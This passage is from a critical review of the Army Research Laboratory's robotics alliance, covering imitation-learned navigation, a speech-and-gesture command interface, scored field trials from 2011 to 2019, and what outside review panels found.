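Here $\phi_{\text{demo}}$ is the feature count along the demonstrated route, $D_s$ is how often the robot would visit cell $s$ with the current weights, and $\eta$ is the step size. The sum is therefore the feature count expected with those weights.

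In this example with invented numbers, a person drives by road instead of taking a shorter route over grass. Every cell starts with a cost of 1, and the step size is 0.1.

| Route | Road cells | Grass cells | Cost before | Cost after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Shortcut | 4 | 4 | 8 | 7.3 |

At first the model assigns the demonstrated route a probability of 12%. The update lowers the cost of a road cell to 0.47 and raises the cost of a grass cell to 1.35, which increases the route's probability to 93%. The real program uses many more routes and features.

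This method is designed to match the features of the demonstrations, whereas the rule for "left of" requires each demonstrated path to be optimal. Wigness and colleagues preferred matching because the stricter rule works badly when a person drives imperfectly or the available features can't fully explain the route.

The researchers taught the robot the road-edge behaviour with six demonstrations at one site, then tested it at another, a training village with dirt and gravel roads. They compared the robot's route with a person's by averaging the distance from each point on the robot's route to the nearest point on the person's. The learned planner came closer on average to the person's route than a standard planner did at eight of nine test sites. At the ninth, where the road was narrow and there was less grass to follow, the robot left the road.

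There are reasons for some caution about those results. The standard planner took only obstacles into account, so nothing in it favored staying near grass. Satellite positioning was sometimes off by 2 or 3 m near buildings, which was as large as many of the differences between planners, although the researchers realigned the starting points to correct for it. A person also drove each route first, so the robot had a map of the terrain before its own attempt.

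The evidence is clearer for the covert behaviour. In the last few hours of a field trip, the team recorded four new demonstrations, retrained the robot and tested it. The robot stayed an average of 1.4 m from the human route, compared with 5.2 m for the standard planner, but this result comes from only one site.

In a harder task, the robot had to follow the road edge while avoiding danger zones, which people marked on a map as if they had intelligence about explosives. This took 12 demonstrations. The robot drove around the zones, but not always on the same side as the demonstrator had, so its distance scores were only slightly better than the standard planner's.

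*Improving Autonomous Robotic Navigation Using Imitation Learning* lists the 2018 method among approaches that may take a lot of resources to train. The later version limited each retraining session to 30 seconds. A person could take over with a game controller, demonstrate a better route and hand control back. In one trial the robot started with random weights, and after three demonstrations it still planned to drive on the grass. A fourth corrected this, and two more taught it to avoid danger zones.

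### Speech, gestures and a tablet

In October 2014 the University of Central Florida, MIT and ARL tested a more natural way of giving orders to a robot running the alliance's shared software. People could speak, make gestures with an instrumented glove, or use a tablet that showed a map, the robot's camera view and its current command. While the robot was driving, they could pause it, turn it or cancel the order by speech or gesture.

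In one deliberately ambiguous case, the testers placed two barrels at equal distances from a building and told the robot to go to "the traffic barrel near the building". The robot could not tell which one they meant, so it asked, and the person chose a barrel on the screen.

*A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming*, by Barber, Howard and Walter, describes how the prototype worked. A Microsoft speech recogniser accepted only phrases from a prepared grammar, and each order had to begin with the robot's call sign, as in "husky, navigate to the car near the building." Another program, trained on 43 annotated instructions, translated the words into the Tactical Behavior Specification. It translated all the test commands correctly, but they followed just seven sentence patterns. The median processing time was 0.57 seconds, nearly all of it for translation. The glove could recognise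 pointing, but the system did not yet use pointing to work out what phrases such as "that building" referred to.

Hill, Barber and Evans (2015), in *Achieving The Vision Of Effective Soldier-Robot Teaming*, report that people liked the interface and that it performed well. Childers and colleagues report that the speech commands were too constrained for ordinary military communication, that the tablet needed better drag-and-drop controls, and that the gestures, though easy to learn, might be tiring over time.

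Robots that follow language instructions now commonly use large neural networks trained on images and text, so a command can refer to things that engineers didn't list in advance. Some of these networks turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Others identify the place or object the instruction refers to, and a conventional planner then computes the route.

### What "teammate" meant in practice

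ARL had hoped the 2014 robot would do more. Hill, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Human-Robot Interaction (HRI)*, imagined telling it to watch the back of a building and report suspicious activity. The robot would show that it had understood, perhaps by pointing a laser at the building. It would then choose its own observation post, approach cautiously along a wall, and rejoin the unit. They wanted the soldier and robot to share a mental model of the mission.

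In the tests, the robot's role as a teammate was to follow an order about landmarks, show its progress on a screen, and ask a person to choose when the order was ambiguous. Oh and colleagues argued that people could understand the robot's decisions by looking at the objects it had predicted. A soldier could see a predicted barrel and infer why the robot was heading toward it. But the published tests include no conversation in which the robot gave its reasons, discussed another route, or questioned whether the order made sense.

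Stuart Young, the alliance's manager, later acknowledged that the original plan for a complete "cognitive architecture" had been too difficult. In AFCEA's *Technologies Come Together for Army Robots*, he described a more limited near-term partnership in which people work out why a task needs doing and robots handle the lower-level work.

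## Field trials and stated results

According to Childers and colleagues, ARL's staff worked with the developers of the alliance's robots to understand each technology, then wrote the test procedure independently. The staff wanted to see how well a robot did its intended job and to push it far enough to expose its weaknesses. They often had to adjust a test to what the robot and its sensors could do. If a technology was not ready for an integrated research assessment, ARL tested it on a single task.

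### The first trials

The baseline test took place in August 2011 at Fort Indiantown Gap, an Army training site in Pennsylvania. *Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance (RCTA) 2011 Baseline Assessment Experimental Strategy* (Bodt, 2011) describes the plan for a Talon robot to drive itself over pavement, gravel and grass, on level ground and on slopes. The robot would also face drops of 5, 10 and 15 inches, with a safety line attached in case it fell badly.

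Bodt wanted conditions that ranged from easy to impossible, because ARL would learn little from a test that the robot always failed. Testers could not change the robot's settings between the easier and harder versions of a test, because they would then not have known whether the conditions or the settings had caused a different result.

The Talon could map its surroundings and record video, but under Bodt's plan it had no software to identify objects in the video. Analysts would identify them by eye, as a baseline for later recognition software. Childers and colleagues later described the same robot as capable of object detection, which seems to overstate its abilities.

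In May 2012 ARL tested whether a robot with an arm could dig for buried wires. The fourth integrated assessment, planned for early 2013, never took place because the technology was not ready. ARL ran single-task tests of grasping, motion planning and whole-body manipulation instead.

The fifth trial took place in December 2013 and covered perception and navigation in an urban training area. Jean Oh of NREC co-wrote ARL's report on it. Childers and colleagues give the trial's purpose but no score. The closest published figure is the developers' own count of 35 successes in 46 runs, from tests that began the same month.

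### The October 2014 missions

The alliance's main mid-programme trial took place at Fort Indiantown Gap in October 2014. In a complete mission, the robot had to drive to a position beside a building, find a door, and detect anyone who came out. It used Carnegie Mellon's scene labelling and command-following software along with the partners' work. There was time for 17 complete missions, and an observer scored each from 0 to 100, in steps of 20, for how much of it the robot had accomplished.

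| Runs | Order | Expected difficulty | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | "Screen the back of the building" | A bar with a complicated front but easily visible back doors | 40, 100, 80, 100, 100, 100 |
| 7–9, 14 | "Screen the back of the building behind the car" | Picking out a church beyond a parked military vehicle | 20, 100, 100, 100 |
| 10–13 | "Screen the front of the building" | Telling the church's doors from its shutters | 100, 40, 60, 100 |
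| 15–17 | Watch the right-hand side of whichever building stood to the left of the gas pump | Several buildings in view, two of which fitted the order | 100, 100, 80 |

Eleven of the 17 missions scored 100. With so few runs, the robot's underlying success rate on these tasks could plausibly have been anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The other six fell short for these reasons:

- **Run 1 (40):** The robot headed into the wall of the bar and the team stopped it. Researchers blamed a slow network, which delayed updates to the world model. They reduced the quality of the video feed, and the problem did not recur.
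- **Run 3 (80):** The robot reached the right position but faced the wrong door, and communication with the operator's interface failed.
- **Run 7 (20):** The robot went off course and the team stopped it.
- **Run 11 (40):** The software crashed while the robot was navigating.
- **Run 12 (60):** The software restarted after the robot had finished navigating but before it had looked for a door.
- **Run 17 (80):** The robot reached the right position, but the battery failed on the computer that detected people.

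Childers and colleagues state that none of these failures was attributed to semantic navigation, door detection or pedestrian detection. That is hard to reconcile with run 7, where the researchers reported that the robot went off course because it chose a building other than the church. Working out which building an order refers to is a central part of semantic navigation.

For the remaining runs with that order, the team started the robot closer to the church so that it could see the building more clearly. All three scored 100. Childers and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that when the robot had to travel further among several buildings, it tended to wander unless its orders included landmarks or its starting position favoured the right building.

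In runs 15 to 17, two buildings reasonably matched the order, so an operator also helped by using the interface to direct the robot to the correct one. The alliance intended robots to get this kind of help, but with it, the scores for these runs don't measure the robot's understanding alone.

The robot could score 100 even with an inaccurate world model. At the end of run 15, it had recorded the bar's porch as two walls and placed a nonexistent car and traffic barrel beside the building. It still reached the right position and detected the person who came out of the door. Such errors did little harm unless they involved the landmark or destination named in the order.

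ARL deliberately built these missions from tasks that the robot had already shown it could do. It had first run a harder experiment, with more complicated orders and surroundings, to find the limits of the robot's navigation, door detection and tracking of people. Childers and colleagues say the missions avoided such failures because the tasks were easier, not because the robot had improved.

The results from the 17 missions include no scores for the harder experiment, which Lennon and colleagues, including Oh, Suppé and Navarro-Serment of Carnegie Mellon, describe in a separate 2015 ARL report. The missions therefore measure how reliably the robot could perform in sequence tasks it could already do individually. It usually moved from one task to the next successfully. Five of the six shortfalls involved trouble with networks, software or a battery, but they would still have left a door unwatched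 for a soldier relying on the robot.

### Finding and grasping an object

In a separate trial that month, a Husky with an arm and gripper searched a room about 30 feet square for a red gas can. ARL varied where the can stood, which way its spout pointed, and what else was in the room. The robot found, grasped and lifted the can in 15 of 25 runs. In seven more it found the can and reached a workable position but could not grasp it, and in three it failed outright. It succeeded in seven of eight extra runs in a more realistic, cluttered setting.

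The spout mattered because the software used it to work out which way the can was facing. Objects next to the can also caused failures, mainly by leaving no room for the arm rather than by hiding the can. Sometimes the arm itself blocked the camera's view. Successful runs averaged about three and a half minutes when the can was in the middle of the room and about eight when it was near a wall, where it took longer to find. Childers and colleagues concluded that a robot should be able to move an object into a better position before trying to grasp it.

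The sources don't identify who wrote the search and grasping software, so the result can't be credited to Carnegie Mellon. Several of the single-task tests that month clearly belonged to its partners. A Jet Propulsion Laboratory robot braced itself with one hand while reaching for an object with the other. It succeeded in seven of eight runs, although two of those took a second grasp. Florida State's robot got close to its goal while avoiding obstacles in 20 of 27 runs. It did better on asphalt than on concrete or grass.

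### The closing event in 2019

The alliance had planned to hold its final event at Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, according to the Army Research Laboratory, but held it at NREC on 17 October 2019. Carnegie Mellon hosted the event, but not all the robots shown were its own.

AFCEA's *Perception, Manipulation and Teaming Generate Army Robotics Achievements* describes three achievements. In one, LLAMA, a four-legged robot, used laser sensing and information about its own abilities to choose between climbing over an obstacle and walking around it. The Army Research Laboratory was developing LLAMA with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, according to The Robot Report. Neither account of LLAMA mentions Carnegie Mellon.

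AFCEA reported that a tracked robot opened a small case and took out a bag, then cleared debris from a path outdoors. AFCEA doesn't name the robot, but the description fits RoMan, ARL's debris-clearing machine. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers test human-like robots* (2019) lists Carnegie Mellon as one of five partners in that work, with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the University of Washington, the University of Pennsylvania and General Dynamics. It does not specify what each contributed.

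The third robot, a small wheeled machine, faced two sealed barrels on a path. It nudged each one to find out which was lighter, then moved the lighter one aside so that soldiers could pass. AFCEA does not identify the robot's developers.

The published accounts of these demonstrations omit how many times each robot tried a task, how often it failed, and how much the organisers had prepared the scene. The same details are missing for RoMan's exercise shortly before the event, in which it dragged a tree limb and opened a container. None of the accounts describes a repeat of the 2014 door-watching missions, which would have shown how much the robots had improved in five years.

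In the U.S. Army's *Army plans tech demos for ground combat vehicles at October event*, published before the event, Hebert and Young discussed progress. Hebert said that cameras and range sensors had become much better, computing power had increased greatly, and researchers now had large amounts of data and the tools to annotate it. New machine-learning methods could use all of this. His explanation is convincing, but most of those advances came from the wider technology industry, so they are weak evidence of what the alliance achieved.

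Young claimed more broadly that the alliance had "fundamentally disrupted thinking" about autonomy in government and industry. After the event he told the Army Research Laboratory that robots had gone from having purely metric information to using concepts as people do. The 2014 robot did use concepts such as "building" and "behind", but only a short list of them, and in run 7 it went wrong even with a simple order.

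Young also said that robots were slow and that soldiers would not accept ones that broke easily. He wanted the robots' software and intelligence, as well as their hardware, to be more resilient. Two months after the event, he told AFCEA in an interview that there was "still a lot of brittleness" in the combined system, but that it "fundamentally works". A brittle system works in familiar conditions and fails when they change. ARL's director, Philip Perconti, said there was "a long way to go" before robots would be commonplace.

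### What outside reviewers found

Panels of outside experts reviewed ARL's robotics research about every two years. A National Research Council panel did the first review in July 2011. It called the two alliances' combined research cutting edge, but its comments on particular areas were more mixed.

The panel called progress on robot intelligence "slow but incremental". Many projects were working on the same problems without learning from each other, and the panel complained that the mapping teams weren't talking to one another. It thought terrain and object recognition worked very well on large datasets, but suggested testing programs on entirely new data because researchers usually trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset. It also noted that robots designed around Western buildings might not be able to handle a blanket hung in a doorway.

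The 2014 missions didn't fully resolve that concern because they took place at the site of the 2011 baseline, and the developers had spent months testing at a Pennsylvania training site that was probably the same one. Wigness and colleagues later came closer to what the panel wanted by teaching a robot to follow road edges at one site and testing it at another.

After 2011, the reviews concentrated on research by ARL's own staff. They indicate whether ARL was addressing the weaknesses the first panel had found, but they aren't enough to determine how good Carnegie Mellon's work was.

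The August 2013 panel, in the National Research Council's *2013-2014 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2014), praised the quality of many projects but could not see how they fitted together. It asked for measurable goals and more work on combining components into systems. It also questioned why ARL was using a model of human thinking for mapping, which other methods already did well. It suggested that the model would be better used for a mission to go behind a building and watch a door for persons of interest. The alliance tested nearly the same mission 14 months later, although its planners had been using a back door as an example since 2011.

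By July 2015 the reviewers rated the research on human-robot interaction as top quality. In the National Academies' *2015-2016 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2017), they still wanted numerical milestones and a formal process for bringing projects together. They found no perception project that stood out as ready for faster deployment, though the closest was a method for dividing a scene into regions, such as vegetation and drivable ground, with little human labelling. The reviewers named Carnegie Mellon among the universities that gave ARL access to leading computer-vision researchers, but did not review the universities' projects.

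The July 2017 panel saw continual improvement and called ARL's research alliances productive. But according to the National Academies' *2017-2018 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2018), researchers in intelligence and control still had no common benchmarks or test scenarios, which made it hard to judge how useful their methods were. The panel also thought ARL's work on a human-like cognitive architecture was unlikely to be part of a working system within five to seven years. Young later admitted that the alliance's original plan for such an architecture had been too difficult.

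The quality of individual projects seems to have been high throughout, but problems of coordination and measurement lasted for most of the decade. The lack of figures from the 2019 event is more concerning because reviewers had been asking for years for a common test that would have let ARL compare its robots over time.

In 2011 ARL presented the review panel with no research on arming robots. The panel considered this a gap because it believed the Army needed armed robots, and it suggested research questions such as how a robot could hit a moving target. By 2017 ARL had a project called Wingman, which was building a simulator for an armed unmanned vehicle that had automated targeting and worked alongside a crewed vehicle. The panel judged it one of three outstanding programmes. The panel listed mostly Army and Navy organisations as partners and did not mention Carnegie Mellon or the alliance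 in connection with the project.

The Army was aware of public unease about such work. In the U.S. Army's *Army researchers consider future autonomous robots*, a researcher named Osteen said there would always be a human in the loop as far as the United States was concerned. This is a statement of intent that leaves open what the human would have to approve.

### What passed to later programmes

The clearest transfer involved semantic perception. In December 2019, AFCEA reported that ARL was passing work by its researcher Maggie Wigness to the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center for advanced development. Carnegie Mellon had contributed to the underlying research through Munoz's terrain classifier and Navarro-Serment's work with Wigness. But AFCEA's account of the transfer does not name the university, and the team later replaced the classifier with a neural network, so it is unclear whether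 the transfer included any Carnegie Mellon software.

Carnegie Mellon researchers published the basic learning method behind this driving, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in 2008, two years before the alliance began. The alliance added a way to use it on a robot in the field with only a handful of demonstrations. Wigness also told AFCEA that the method had emerged from the alliance about five years earlier, which gives the alliance too much credit.

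Other transfers have less to do with Carnegie Mellon. ARL hired former students funded by its research alliances, and the 2013 reviewers thought these hires were making important contributions. A model of how people come to trust robots, developed for the alliance, became the basis for research on an automated vehicle at the Army's tank and automotive research centre. AFCEA reported in 2018 that ARL had also fielded software that helps bomb-disposal robots right themselves after a fall, but the 2013 reviewers had assessed this work as ARL's own research.

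Young told The Robot Report that self-driving car companies were using techniques "we developed", without naming a company or a technique. The claim is plausible because many robotics researchers have moved into that industry, but it can't be checked without those details.

By the time the alliance closed, Young was also running ARL's next, narrower programme, on artificial intelligence for manoeuvre and mobility. He said the alliance had studied a very wide range of problems, but ARL would now concentrate on those that mattered to the Army's combat-vehicle team, especially off-road driving.

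He predicted that some of the semantic navigation work would be in the Army's first robotic combat vehicle and its optionally manned fighting vehicle, which he expected in 2028. He also said that the first robots the Army deployed would still be teleoperated.
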